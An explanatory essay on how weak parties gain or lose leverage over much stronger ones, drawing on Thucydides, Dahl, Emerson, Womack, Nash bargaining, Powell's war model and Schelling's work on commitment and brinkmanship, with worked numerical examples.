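# How Weaker Parties Influence Far Stronger Ones, and When They Cannot

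## What leverage is and how it differs from strength

People have long argued about whether a weak party can influence a much stronger one, and many begin with a line from the historian Thucydides. In 416 BC, envoys from Athens, then the leading naval power in Greece, told the rulers of the small island of Melos to submit. Thucydides presents the exchange as a dialogue. In Richard Crawley's translation, *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914), the Athenians decline to discuss justice, which they think matters only between equals in power. Otherwise, they say, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must." The Melians refused to submit, and Athens destroyed their community. Long (2022), in *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics*, calls the episode one of the favourite morality plays of his field, international relations, and doubts that an ancient Greek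 island has much in common with a small state today.

The Athenian sentence mixes a view about justice with a prediction, and only the prediction can be tested. Taken literally, the prediction has little content, since everybody does what they can. It has more if "the strong" means the side with more total resources and "what they can" means whatever they like. The thesis is then that total resources settle the outcome, whatever the weaker side does.

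A party's strength is its total resources, such as wealth, arms, numbers or skill, and the stronger party is the one with more. Leverage is the ability to change what another party does by affecting something that party cares about. A police officer who carries a protester off the road uses only strength. If she threatens a fine and the protester gets up, she has used leverage, which worked only because the protester minds losing the money.

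### Power as a stock and power as a relation

It is tempting to treat power as a stock, like money in a bank, so that whoever has more of it wins. The political scientist David Baldwin found a pure specimen of this view in an index that Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, published in 1975. As Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, an article of 1979, describes it, Cline scored forty countries with this formula:

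Perceived power = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

Cline measured countries' power by their population and territory, economy, military, strategic purpose and the will to pursue that purpose. The Soviet Union scored 67.5 and the United States 35, partly because Cline rated Soviet strategy at 0.8 and American strategy at 0.3. The scores don't show whom the Soviet Union could influence, or on what subject.

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl had already defined power differently, as a relation between people. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man who stands on a street corner and commands every driver to keep to the right has no power over them, even if they all obey, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the same drivers down a side street has some power over them, because they would not otherwise have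 gone that way.

Dahl turned the idea into a subtraction. Take the probability that B does some act x when A makes a move, and subtract the probability that B does x when A makes no move:

M = P(B does x | A acts) − P(B does x | A does not act)

In his example, a student called Jones has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it, the chance stays at 1 in 100 and M is zero. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100 and M is 0.98. Neither man is richer or stronger in the second case than in the first. The professor's right to fail students is the base of his power, but it has no effect until he finds a means of using it, here the threat.

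Such measures of power cannot readily be compared across people and subjects. Dahl estimated that he could get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon with near certainty, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He saw no non-arbitrary way to say which of them had more power. The same problem arises with countries. Long (2017) points out in *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship* that Bangladesh has fifteen times the population of Sweden, but Sweden is home to the clothing chain H&M, so Bangladesh's larger population may not help it when the issue is garment production.

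The relational view also captures influence that runs upwards. Dahl imagines a corporation whose president announces new policies and gets instant compliance from his senior staff, but the head of sales had proposed every one of those policies to him beforehand. Someone relying on the organisation chart would wrongly conclude that the president runs the company.

Leverage is hard to measure because nobody observes both what the stronger party did and what it would have done without the weaker party's efforts. A great power that seems to give way to a small ally may have been about to change course anyway, in which case the ally had no influence on the decision. Dahl admitted that his formal definition of power calls for observations that researchers often cannot make.

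### The paradox of unrealized power

Baldwin noticed that predictions based on resources often fail, and he called this "the paradox of unrealized power". For example, the United States failed in Vietnam despite having so many nuclear weapons and soldiers, while tiny Israel has a lot of influence on American foreign policy.

Assets that are useful for one purpose may be useless for another. Baldwin thought this explained a strong side's failure better than the common reply that it had the means but lacked the skill or the will to use them. He compared the strong side to someone holding a great bridge hand in a game of poker. Aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but they were no use for rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American naval ship that North Korea seized in 1968. Some assets even become handicaps. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with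 nuclear attack would be sure to lose.

He had two reasons for preferring this answer. First, blaming a failure on poor skill or weak will lets an analyst rescue any estimate of power. Someone who counted two-headed goats as a military asset could still blame a lost war on the leaders' lack of will. Second, it hides the target's role. If A threatens to beat B and B is a masochist, the threat won't work however well A delivers it. An analyst estimating A's power therefore has to consider whom A wants to influence, what A wants them to do, and what they value before counting A's tanks.

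That question removes much of the surprise at weak actors' influence, though probably not all of it. After any upset, an analyst can claim that the contest required resources the stronger side lacked, but this is no better than claiming that its leaders lacked resolve. The claim explains the result only if the analyst specifies the kind of contest beforehand, as Baldwin asks. He also grants that some resources are useful in more kinds of contest than others, among them money, time, information and a reputation for making credible threats and promises. A rich state therefore still has some useful resources when the issue changes. Even after identifying the kind of contest, an analyst must still work out which side has more of the resources that matter in it.

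### Dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants what A controls, and shrinks as those things become easier to get elsewhere.

Emerson gives the example of two children who like playing together and have nobody else to play with. They need each other equally, so they take turns and neither gives orders. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends only the first. The first child now has someone else to play with when the second sulks, but the second still has no other playmate. Emerson expects the first child to gradually come to dominate the second, who will agree to more of the first child's wishes, perhaps without either understanding why. The balance between them shifts because of a friendship outside the pair, even though neither child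 has become stronger or cleverer.

Dependence in this sense means how much a party would lose by going without something, and trade figures can be a misleading measure of it. A country that imports sand can easily buy it from someone else, and one that imports caviar can stop eating it, so Baldwin would call neither country dependent. A country's dependence on imported oil is what it would have to give up to do without the oil, regardless of the price it pays. The sand example illustrates replaceability, which is how easily a party can get the same thing from another supplier.

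Emerson's equation applies in both directions, so the weaker party's power over the stronger equals the stronger party's dependence on the weaker. Total resources are not part of the equation. A far stronger party is therefore open to influence if it badly needs something it can get only from the weaker one. The Athenians were right about cases in which the stronger party wants nothing that the weaker party controls, because the weaker party then has no leverage.

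Four changes can shift an uneven relation back towards balance. The second child can lose interest in playing, or find new friends. He can make the first child value his company more, and Emerson thinks flattery and prestige work well for this because the giver loses little by offering them. Or he can join forces with the third child, so that the first has nobody else to play with. Emerson saw the trade union as an example of this last change. His scheme is mostly a set of definitions, and he left exactly how wanting and availability combine to further research. He does report two experiments that fit the scheme, in which people conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them.

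### What each side gets without an agreement

Emerson extended the word "dependence" to cover nearly every form of power, including threats. From here on, "dependence" will mean only the loss a party suffers when another stops supplying something, not the loss when that other party sets out to do harm.

Suppose a shop makes £1,000 a week and a gang demands a cut. Without the gang, the shopkeeper would keep the whole £1,000. This is the no-interaction baseline, what each party would have if the other did not exist. If the shopkeeper stays and refuses to pay, the gang breaks the windows and the shop makes £400 that week. This is the disagreement point, what each party gets if they fail to agree, including any harm they then do each other. The shopkeeper could instead rent premises from a landlord across town and make £600 a week there. This is the shopkeeper's outside option, the best deal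 a party can get by leaving and dealing with someone else.

Now the gang asks for £300. Paying leaves the shopkeeper with £700, which is better than moving or having the windows broken, so the shopkeeper may well pay. The shop is still £300 a week worse off than it would be without gangs. A weaker party's agreement to a deal therefore shows that the deal was better than the alternatives, but not that the party benefited from the relationship. The shopkeeper is not quite helpless, though, because the gang cannot demand much more than £400 without driving the shop away and losing the income altogether.

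All of this assumes that the shopkeeper believes the threat to break the windows. A threat or promise is credible if its maker would have reason to carry it out when the time came. Breaking windows earns nothing and risks arrest, so a thief who is only passing through has little reason to do it once the shopkeeper has refused. A gang that collects from the whole street does have a reason, because the other shopkeepers will see whether it punishes a refusal. For the weaker side, credible promises may matter more than credible threats. If nothing stops the gang from coming back next week and asking for £350, the shopkeeper has little reason to believe its promise that £300 will be the last payment.

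### Unequal neighbours

Most unequal pairs of states do not relate to each other as the shopkeeper and the gang do. Brantly Womack, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, has developed a general theory of how these pairs relate. In the *Introduction* (2015) to his book *Asymmetry and International Relationships*, he limits the theory to pairs in which the smaller state cannot threaten the larger, and the larger cannot force its preferences on the smaller without losses it would find unacceptable.

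When one state is much larger than another, it has proportionally less at stake in the relationship, so it pays less attention. For the smaller state the relationship may be the most important one it has, so it watches every change. In the 2025 article *Contra Schelling*, Womack suggests treating the connection as two relationships, A to B and B to A, because each side's exposure to the other shapes how it sees the other, and each tends to project its own situation onto the other. A large state can easily mistake its smaller neighbour's caution for insolence.

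Peace between a larger and a smaller state rests on an exchange of deference for autonomy. In *Basic Structure of Asymmetric Relationships*, Womack (2015) describes the larger state as recognising the smaller one's right to run its own affairs, while the smaller state behaves in a way that acknowledges the difference in power. Each depends on the other. A small state that gets no such recognition has reason to fear for its interests and its identity, and if it then presents itself as a challenger, it tempts the larger state to use its superior means to bring it into line. Small states also protect themselves through partnerships with several countries. Vietnam has formal partnerships with China, Russia, the United States, India, Japan and Australia, and Womack argues that having so many strengthens its bargaining position with each.

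A weaker party can gain leverage by giving a relationship more attention than the stronger party does. In *Asymmetry of power and attention in alliance politics*, Shin, Izatt and Moon examine two disputes in which South Korea obtained concessions from the United States. One began after an American military vehicle killed two schoolgirls in 2002, and the other grew out of mass protests over beef imports in 2008. They argue that the alliance was more central to the South Koreans, who could therefore give it more attention and get their way. Because both cases are successes, they illustrate how the mechanism might work but not how often it does.

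Womack's theory excludes by definition cases like Melos, in which the larger side can impose its will with little loss to itself. It therefore describes relations in which force would bring the larger side too much loss, but does not explain what makes the loss so great. Womack does not claim that inequality explains everything. In his *Introduction* he accepts that differences in regime and ideology explain more of the contrast between American relations with Canada and with Cuba than differences in size do.

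### Being left alone, better terms and a changed policy

A weaker party may want autonomy, as the Melians did. It may accept the relationship and want better terms, such as a higher price or a smaller tribute. Or it may want the stronger party to change a policy, perhaps one that has little to do with the weaker party. People sometimes disagree about whether the weak have influence only because they have different aims in mind.

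A weaker party can be left alone without having any leverage. A poor and remote village may keep its independence because nobody thinks it worth conquering, and by Dahl's subtraction its influence is then zero, since the stronger party would have stayed away regardless. This safety ends when the stronger party's interests change. To get better terms, the weaker party needs the stronger one to want or fear something from it. Changing the stronger party's policy usually takes even more, since other people inside the stronger party may have reasons to keep the policy as it is. Long proposes that a small state seeking to change a great power's policy should ask how far its wishes are from the current policy, how much the issue matters to the great power's policymakers, and whether those policymakers agree among themselves.

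A weaker state's aims can conflict, though they need not. In the late 1940s and 1950s, three Central American governments faced the same far stronger neighbour, the United States. Nicaragua sought close ties and American support. Guatemala sought more autonomy but ultimately failed to get it. Costa Rica won considerable room for manoeuvre while still enjoying American protection. Long uses the contrast to show that an unequal relationship shapes what a weaker state wants but does not determine it, since regime type and domestic politics also affected what the three governments did. He also doubts that autonomy and influence have to be opposites, and he reverses the Athenians' claim about the strong to ask when and how the weak can do what they wish.

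### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on that question. Formal models of bargaining, threats, contests and long-shot efforts come first because they show what a claim about leverage has to assume, although they cannot show that real people meet those assumptions. Next come laboratory experiments, which put people in unequal positions and observe what they do, usually for small sums of money. Statistical records of wars, threats and uprisings involve real stakes, but weaker parties choose many of their own fights, so the recorded disputes are not a representative sample. The case histories that follow cover small states facing great powers and central African villages that traded with armed caravans. They can trace how leverage works or fails step by step, but they are few and were chosen because someone found them interesting. Models of humans facing a far more capable artificial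 agent come last because there is no historical record to check them against and much depends on how well the earlier findings carry over.

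## Bargaining models: dependence, outside options and replaceability

The gang that asked the shopkeeper for £300 a week could have asked for £100 or £390, and paying would still have been the shopkeeper's best choice. For years economists could not say where in such a range a deal would fall. They tended to put it down to a vague "bargaining ability", as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein recall in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989). Later models explain the outcome by what each side gets without a deal, how long it can wait and how easily the other side can replace it.

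### Sharing the gain from a deal

The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), imagined two rational people of equal bargaining skill who know each other's tastes. He looked for a deal that would meet a few plausible conditions. No other deal should be better for both of them. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. And if some deals they would not have chosen anyway become impossible, their choice should stay the same. Nash proved that only one deal meets these conditions, whatever units measure each person's satisfaction. It is the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

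(s − s₀) × (w − w₀)

Here s and w are what the stronger and the weaker party get from the deal, and s₀ and w₀ are what they get without one, which is the disagreement point. In Nash's example, Bill barters a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale of satisfaction and Jack gains 5 on his. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap has a higher one. The two scales have different units, so these numbers don't show that Bill did better than Jack.

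If the parties can pay each other, and each values every pound equally, then under the rule each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever the deal adds. The shopkeeper makes £400 with broken windows and £1,000 with whole ones, so a deal adds £600, and the gang's half is the £300 it asked for.

Suppose two parties can make 100 together, while the stronger would make 80 alone and the weaker nothing. A deal adds 20. If they split that gain equally, the weaker party gets 10 and the stronger 90. If the weaker party can damage something the stronger one owns, leaving it with only 50 if they don't agree, a deal adds 50 and the weaker party gets 25.

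If instead the stronger party can do the damage, and can push the weaker down to −40, a deal adds 60. The weaker party then accepts −40 plus 30, which is −10. Like the shopkeeper, it ends up worse off than if the two had never met. If both can do this damage, the weaker party gets 5. All four results come from one formula:

w = (100 + w₀ − s₀) / 2

Wealth doesn't affect the deal if it raises the stronger party's payoff equally with and without an agreement. If the stronger party had another million in the bank, which it kept either way, the weaker party would still get 10.

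The formula also shows that a threat of harm improves a party's terms only if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the party making it. If the weaker party has to spend 10 to inflict the loss of 30, it gets 20 instead of 25. If it has to spend 30, it gets 10, the same as if it could do no harm.

Wealth can still matter if it changes how much each side fears ending up with nothing. Suppose both sides get nothing without a deal, and the weaker party is so poor that its satisfaction rises only with the square root of the money it receives. The first few pounds then matter to it far more than the last few. If w is the poor party's share, the product (100 − w) × √w is largest when w is about 33, so the poor party gets a third instead of half. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, makes the general point that the side more averse to risk is keener to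 avoid a breakdown, and the other side can exploit that.

### Choosing what to threaten

In his 1950 article, Nash considered only cases where neither person can affect the other without the other's consent. The disagreement point is then the same as the no-interaction baseline, and nobody ends up worse off for having met. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash dropped this restriction and let the parties choose what they would do to each other if talks failed. Each first commits to a threat, and the two threats together fix the disagreement point from which the parties then bargain. Each therefore picks its threat for its effect on the final deal, and may never have to carry it out.

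*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example with two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Each day there are 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport, and vendors who choose the same place share its customers equally. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second only $1. Without cooperating, both go to the beach, where the first makes $300 and the second $100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at $680, if only the second went to the airport.

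To work out what the first vendor should pay for this, we can use a shortcut that Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) explain in *Cooperative Strategic Games* for cases with money payments. If each vendor cared only about how much more it made than the other, both would still go to the beach, and the first would be $200 ahead. The solution divides the $680 to preserve that lead, giving $440 to the first vendor and $240 to the second. The second vendor makes $80 at the airport, so the first pays it $160.

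The less profitable vendor more than doubles her income by agreeing to stay away from the beach. Her threat to sell there is credible, because without a payment she would rather do so anyway. If the vendors could not pay each other, under Nash's solution they would toss a coin each day for the beach. She would then average only $140, so allowing payments helps the weaker side here.

Many threats are harder to believe. Suppose the stronger party in the earlier example must spend 10 to push the weaker one down to −40. The weaker party gets −5 if the stronger one can commit to doing so, but gets 10 again if it can't, because the threat is not credible. Binmore and colleagues stress that Nash's theory of chosen threats means little unless the threats are real commitments. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) found that enforcing threats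 is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts.

### Patience

Nash's conditions describe only the outcome of bargaining. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model of the bargaining process, which Binmore and colleagues set out. Two people want to divide a sum of money. The first proposes a division, and the second either accepts it or waits one round and proposes another. They take turns until someone accepts. Delay makes the money worth less to each of them. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, £100 next round is worth £90 now.

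Call the first mover's discount factor d1 and the second mover's d2. Let x be the share the first person keeps when proposing, and y the share the second keeps when proposing. The second person will accept anything worth at least as much as waiting a round to get y, so the first offers exactly d2·y and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − d2·y

By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d1·x. Putting one equation into the other gives the first mover's share:

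x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

Suppose the stronger party is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.95 against the weaker party's 0.80. If the stronger party moves first, it gets 0.20/0.24, or about 83 out of 100, and the weaker party gets 17. If the weaker party moves first, it still gets only 21, so patience matters much more than who moves first. If both were equally patient and offers followed each other very quickly, they would split the money equally, as in Nash's solution.

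Wealth can also affect the deal through patience. Muthoo argues that poor people and poor countries tend to be more impatient for a deal, and so get worse terms. But a party can also prepare for a particular dispute, as when a union builds up a strike fund or a firm stockpiles its goods. Before Margaret Thatcher's government confronted the miners' union, it had the Coal Board build up a year's worth of coal. The outcome depended on how long each side could hold out in that dispute. A rich party that urgently needs a settlement may be less patient than a poorer one.

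The exact shares depend heavily on the form that delay costs take. Suppose each round of delay costs the stronger party a fixed sum of 2 and the weaker party 1. Binmore and colleagues report that the side with the lower cost then takes nearly everything, so the weaker party gets all 100 if it moves first and 99 if it moves second. Real disputes are unlikely to depend so completely on a difference of 1, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

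### When leaving is a credible threat

An outside option improves a party's deal only if it is better than what the party would get without it, as an example from Muthoo shows. Aruna would sell her house for anything above £50,000, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally patient, they agree on £60,000. An offer of £58,000 from another buyer doesn't change that price, because Aruna would not give up a £60,000 sale to take it. If the other buyer offers £65,000, Mohan has to match it but needn't pay more. Treating the outside offer as part of the disagreement point and splitting what remains would set the price too high in both cases, at £64,000 and £67,500.

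According to what economists call the outside-option principle, an outside option changes the deal only if it is better than what its holder would have got anyway, and then the holder gets only the value of that option. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) found that this prediction did well against the conventional one in the laboratory. Moving across town would have left the shopkeeper worse off than paying the gang, so by this principle that option doesn't reduce the gang's demand.

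Economists call what a party receives during a dispute its inside option. Unlike an outside option, it enters the disagreement point. Aruna, who is selling her house, can live in it while she haggles, and the more she enjoys living there, the higher the price she can hold out for.

The distinction changes the first example in this section, in which the stronger party had 80 without a deal. The table shows the weaker party's share of 100 when both sides are equally patient and the weaker has nothing without a deal.

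| Stronger party's alternative | Weaker party's share if the stronger has it during the dispute | Weaker party's share if the stronger must leave for good to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 80 | 10 | 20 |

A weaker party therefore has reason to find out whether the other side is comfortable during the dispute or would be comfortable only if it ended the relationship.

The same logic limits some threats of harm. In Muthoo's example, a corrupt policeman catches a thief, Jake, with a stolen million dollars. If the policeman reports him, Jake loses the money and faces a penalty, but the policeman gets nothing. The two settle on a bribe of half a million, however severe the penalty, because the policeman would always rather take the bribe than report Jake. Under Nash's model of binding threats, a penalty as bad for Jake as losing another $400,000 would raise the bribe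 to $700,000. Whether the stronger side can commit itself to doing harm therefore matters a great deal to the weaker one.

The outside-option principle depends on the rules of bargaining. It holds if people can leave only after turning down an offer. If they can also leave as soon as the other side refuses their offer, as when someone makes a final offer by telephone and hangs up, Binmore and colleagues report that several outcomes become possible, including some in which the other side believes the threat to leave. The principle also no longer gives a clear prediction if the parties can choose how to treat each other during the dispute. Busch and Wen (1995) showed in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* that patient and fully informed parties may then reach many different outcomes, some of them after a wasteful delay.

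### How easily the stronger party can find someone else

In Emerson's playground example, the second child lost influence when the first found another friend. Two ideas from coalition theory can be used to measure this loss. Suppose a stronger party needs a supplier to produce 100, and any one of k identical suppliers will do.

The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by breaking away. With two or more suppliers, the core gives them nothing. If one supplier got even 5, the stronger party could break away with another supplier and the two could share that 5.

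The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, measures what a party contributes on average. Imagine everyone arriving in random order, with each person receiving whatever their arrival adds to what the people already there can produce. A party's Shapley value is its average receipt over all the possible orders. Here a supplier adds 100 only if it arrives second, straight after the stronger party. The stronger party comes first with probability 1/(k+1), and this supplier comes next with probability 1/k, so its value is:

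100 / (k(k+1))

A sole supplier gets 50. With two suppliers each gets about 17, and with nine each gets about 1.

If the work instead takes all k suppliers, a supplier adds 100 only if it arrives last. This happens with probability 1/(k+1), so each supplier gets 100/(k+1). With nine suppliers, each gets 10, the same as the stronger party. The core doesn't narrow down the division in this case, because any party can block production and so no smaller group can offer its members more.

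If the nine suppliers form a bloc that acts as one, the stronger party faces a single supplier it cannot do without, and each side gets half.

| Arrangement of nine suppliers | Each supplier | All nine together | Stronger party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, and any one is enough | 1.1 | 10 | 90 |
| Separate, and the work takes all nine | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| One bloc | 5.6 | 50 | 50 |

When any one supplier is enough, forming a bloc multiplies each supplier's share by five. This is the advantage Emerson saw in trade unions. But when all nine suppliers are needed, a bloc lowers their share because it replaces nine separate vetoes with one. Weaker parties with different, indispensable skills may do better by bargaining separately, provided their separate demands don't prevent a deal.

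A bloc of interchangeable suppliers also has trouble staying together. If one of the nine leaves, the stronger party can choose between the defector and the remaining bloc of eight. Each of those two gets about 17, which triples the defector's share and leaves the other eight with about 2 each. Every member is tempted to defect, so the bloc needs some way to punish or prevent it.

Whether a replaceable supplier should expect nothing, as the core implies, or a little, as the Shapley value implies, depends partly on how people meet and negotiate. Binmore and colleagues describe a seller with one item and two possible buyers. Say the item is worth 120 to one buyer and 100 to the other. If the seller can announce a price to both at once, it gets about 100. If it has to telephone them one at a time and bargain separately with each, it gets only about 60 from the keener buyer, as if the other did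 not exist. A stronger party may therefore gain little from having several suppliers unless it can make them compete directly.

With these two buyers, the outside-option principle predicts a price of 100, because the seller could always turn to the second buyer, but that prediction is not certain. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, studied a game of this kind and found support for the prediction when strategies do not depend on earlier bargaining. When strategies can depend on it, patient parties could settle on any price from 60 to 120.

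The weaker side's share also depends on whether new traders keep arriving. Binmore and colleagues review a market model in which buyers and sellers meet at random and newcomers replace those who have made a deal. With nine sellers for every buyer, a seller who makes a sale still gets about a tenth of the gain from the trade. In a similar market with no newcomers, the scarce buyers take all of it.

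People who produce nothing can still have leverage if others cannot proceed without them. Kohlberg and Neyman extended Nash's analysis of chosen threats to large groups and applied it to a regulator whose approval a whole economy needs. They calculate that the regulator's position is worth 25% of total output in bribes or other side payments. With two regulators, the positions are together worth 42% if both must approve, but only 8.5% if approval from either is enough. A single regulator's share falls to about 6% if the expected punishment for blocking output without good reason equals half of the lost output.

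### Enforcement, force and secrets

These divisions are worth little to the weaker party if it cannot collect its share. Nash assumed that agreements are enforceable. The vendor who goes to the airport makes $80 there, less than her $100 at the beach, and depends on the other vendor to hand over $160 that evening. If he doesn't pay, she can go back to the beach the next day. A weaker party that gives up its position for good cannot go back if the other side breaks its promise.

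A stronger party may also be able to take what it wants without an agreement. Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) added this possibility to Rubinstein's model. Two states bargain over territory, and either can attack instead of replying to an offer. The winner of a war takes everything, and both sides bear the costs of fighting.

Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each state holds half. The stronger state would win a war with probability 0.9, but fighting would cost it 20, so war is worth 70 to it. That is more than the 50 it holds, so its threat to attack is credible. In Powell's model, the weaker state then offers 70, just enough to prevent an attack, and keeps 30. Its chance of winning accounts for 10 of that 30, and the cost it can impose accounts for the other 20. If the stronger state's cost were 50, war would be worth only 40 to it, and the weaker state would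 keep its half. If the stronger state were certain to win at no cost, the weaker state would keep nothing. The Athenians' prediction about Melos corresponds to this last case.

War is the outside option here, so the stronger state gets only what war would bring it. If war would also cost the weaker state 20, peace saves the two states 40 in total, and the weaker state keeps all 40. If they split the saving equally, the weaker state would end up with 10 instead of 30.

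Force is also better at taking some things than others. A conqueror can seize this year's grain but still needs someone to grow next year's. The farmers keep some leverage as long as the conqueror cannot easily replace them. They might lose that leverage if the stronger party were an artificial agent that could do the farming itself.

In Powell's model, states that know each other's costs never fight, because the weaker one knows exactly how much to offer. Suppose instead that the weaker state knows only that the stronger one's cost of fighting is either 10 or 30. An offer of 80 would satisfy the stronger state in either case and leave the weaker with 20. An offer of 60 would leave it with 40, but would lead to war if the cost is only 10. If war is worth −10 to the weaker state, and it thinks there is a 70% chance that the cost is 30, the lower offer is worth 25 on average, more than the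 20 it would keep by offering 80. The weaker state therefore rationally offers 60 and accepts a 30% risk of a war that both sides would rather avoid.

Powell finds that this danger generally grows with the gap between what each state holds and what it could expect to win by fighting. A weak state that holds far more than it could defend is at greater risk than one that holds little. His model assumes that gaining territory doesn't make the stronger state any stronger. If it does, giving up territory also leaves the weaker state less able to resist the next demand.

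## Threats, promises and commitment between unequal parties

Nash's theory of chosen threats assumes that each side can bind itself to carry out its threats. The economist Thomas Schelling asked how a party can do this. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argues that a party can gain by giving up some of its own freedom to choose. Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea of commitment came to him in graduate school, and that he then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

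In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than no sale, the buyer gets the house for $16,000. Schelling noticed that the seller could undo this by offering the third person, who earns nothing if the house sells at that price, a small sum to cancel the bet.

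### A threat before and after commitment

The same logic can protect a weak party from a strong one. Suppose a small state has a mine near the border of a much stronger neighbour, which buys the ore. The neighbour moves first and either leaves the mine alone or seizes it. After a seizure, the small state can give in or flood the mine. The numbers are the value of each outcome to each side.

| Outcome | Stronger state | Small state |
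|---|---|---|
| The stronger state leaves the mine alone | 5 | 10 |
| It seizes the mine and the small state gives in | 9 | 4 |
| It seizes the mine and the small state floods it | 1 | 1 |

We can solve a game like this by working backwards from the last decision. After a seizure, the small state gets 4 by giving in and 1 by flooding the mine, so it gives in. The stronger state can foresee this, so it seizes the mine and gets 9 instead of the 5 it would get by leaving the mine alone.

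Now suppose the small state first installs a device that floods the mine as soon as foreign troops enter, and that nobody can switch off. The small state can no longer give in, so the stronger state would get only 1 from a seizure. The stronger state therefore leaves the mine alone, and the small state gets 10. That is 6 more than it would get if it could still give in, and the mine is never flooded.

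This works only if the commitment is conditional, because if the small state flooded the mine straight away, it would have nothing left to threaten. The stronger state must also know about the device before it acts. It can respond in several ways. It can seize the mine before the device is ready. It can commit itself first, perhaps by sending a small advance force that it could not withdraw without humiliation. Or it can take the mine one tunnel at a time, because nobody will believe that the small state would destroy everything over one tunnel. Schelling's answer is to divide the threat as well, with a modest punishment for each step.

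Which side can commit itself to a position depends on laws, institutions and timing, and weak parties have no general advantage. Union officials can stir up their members before wage talks so that accepting less than $2 an hour would cost the officials their posts, and a government can let its legislature or voters limit what it may concede. But Schelling notes that a union bargaining with many employers can stake its reputation on one dispute, while an employer with a single plant and a single union cannot. By the same reasoning, a great power can tell a small state that any concession would have to go to dozens of others. Schelling's remark that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength" is therefore true of only some weaknesses.

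### Being unable to comply

A party that cannot do what a threat demands may be safe from it. Some lorries carry signs saying that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock, and a time lock on a bank vault protects the staff in the same way. Schelling gives the secret ballot as another example. A landlord may want to evict tenants who vote against him, but he cannot find out how they voted. Secrecy has to be compulsory, because a tenant who could choose to show his ballot could be pressured again.

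Being unable to comply with a demand protects the weaker party only if the threatener knows about it before making the threat. Otherwise, both sides may suffer when he carries the threat out. The inability also gives no protection against someone who can take what he wants without the victim's help. And it prevents bargains the weaker party might have wanted, such as a voter selling his vote.

Schelling notes that a government unable to collect taxes or defend itself may receive aid that a more capable one would not. If a country can no longer prevent a disaster that would also hurt its patron, such as its own collapse, the patron has to step in. The country gains this leverage only if its patron cares about preventing the disaster.

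### The threat that leaves something to chance

Often no automatic device exists, and few people will believe a threat to destroy oneself along with an enemy. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) describes a threat that partly avoids this problem. A hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver need not be willing to crash on purpose, because at that speed they might crash by accident, and the risk lasts until the hitchhiker gives in.

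People call this tactic brinkmanship. It turns a dispute into a test of how much shared risk each side will bear, and a weak party can sometimes win that test. Take an island worth 10 to a weaker state and 2 to a stronger one, and a crisis that could end in a war costing each of them 90. A state should stand firm if the chance of war is less than this:

value of winning / (value of winning + cost of war)

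The weaker state can accept a risk of up to 10%, and the stronger one only about 2%. If the risk gradually rises while both stand firm, the stronger state has reason to give way first, even if it has a hundred times as many soldiers. This result depends on the weaker state having more at stake and on the disaster hurting both sides badly. If the war would do only 8 units of harm to the stronger state, that state could accept a risk of 20% and outlast its opponent. A weak party therefore has little to gain from brinkmanship if it is unable to contribute to a serious disaster for the stronger one.

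A threat of this kind is dangerous even when the other side is willing to comply, because the accident may happen before they do. Surviving the threat doesn't show that the risk was small, any more than surviving one round of Russian roulette does. Strong states use the tactic too. Schelling thought that American troops in Europe deterred the Soviet Union partly because a limited war might escalate even if nobody wanted it to. An August 2026 article in War Room, published by the US Army War College, recommended the tactic for deterring a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

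### Womack's criticism

Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* (1966) looks at coercion from a superpower's side. In *Contra Schelling*, Womack identifies three premises behind it: that strategy is adversarial bargaining, that security matters more than other dealings between states, and that the United States dominates its own sphere. He thinks the premises were doubtful even at the time. Schelling recommended bombing North Vietnam in 1964 to signal American resolve, and could not imagine that a "third-rate adversary" would hold out against such a threat, as North Vietnam did.

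Womack argues that coercion works well only when the target has no alternatives. He compares it to gunpowder, which needs compression as well as explosive force. States now have more trading partners and more ways to avoid pressure. China's exports to the United States, for example, are less than half of its exports to the rest of Pacific Asia. Threats also alarm onlookers, who start to reduce their own exposure to the threatening state. Womack therefore distinguishes the credibility of command, which depends on punishment, from the credibility of leadership, which depends on reassuring smaller states that they will keep their autonomy.

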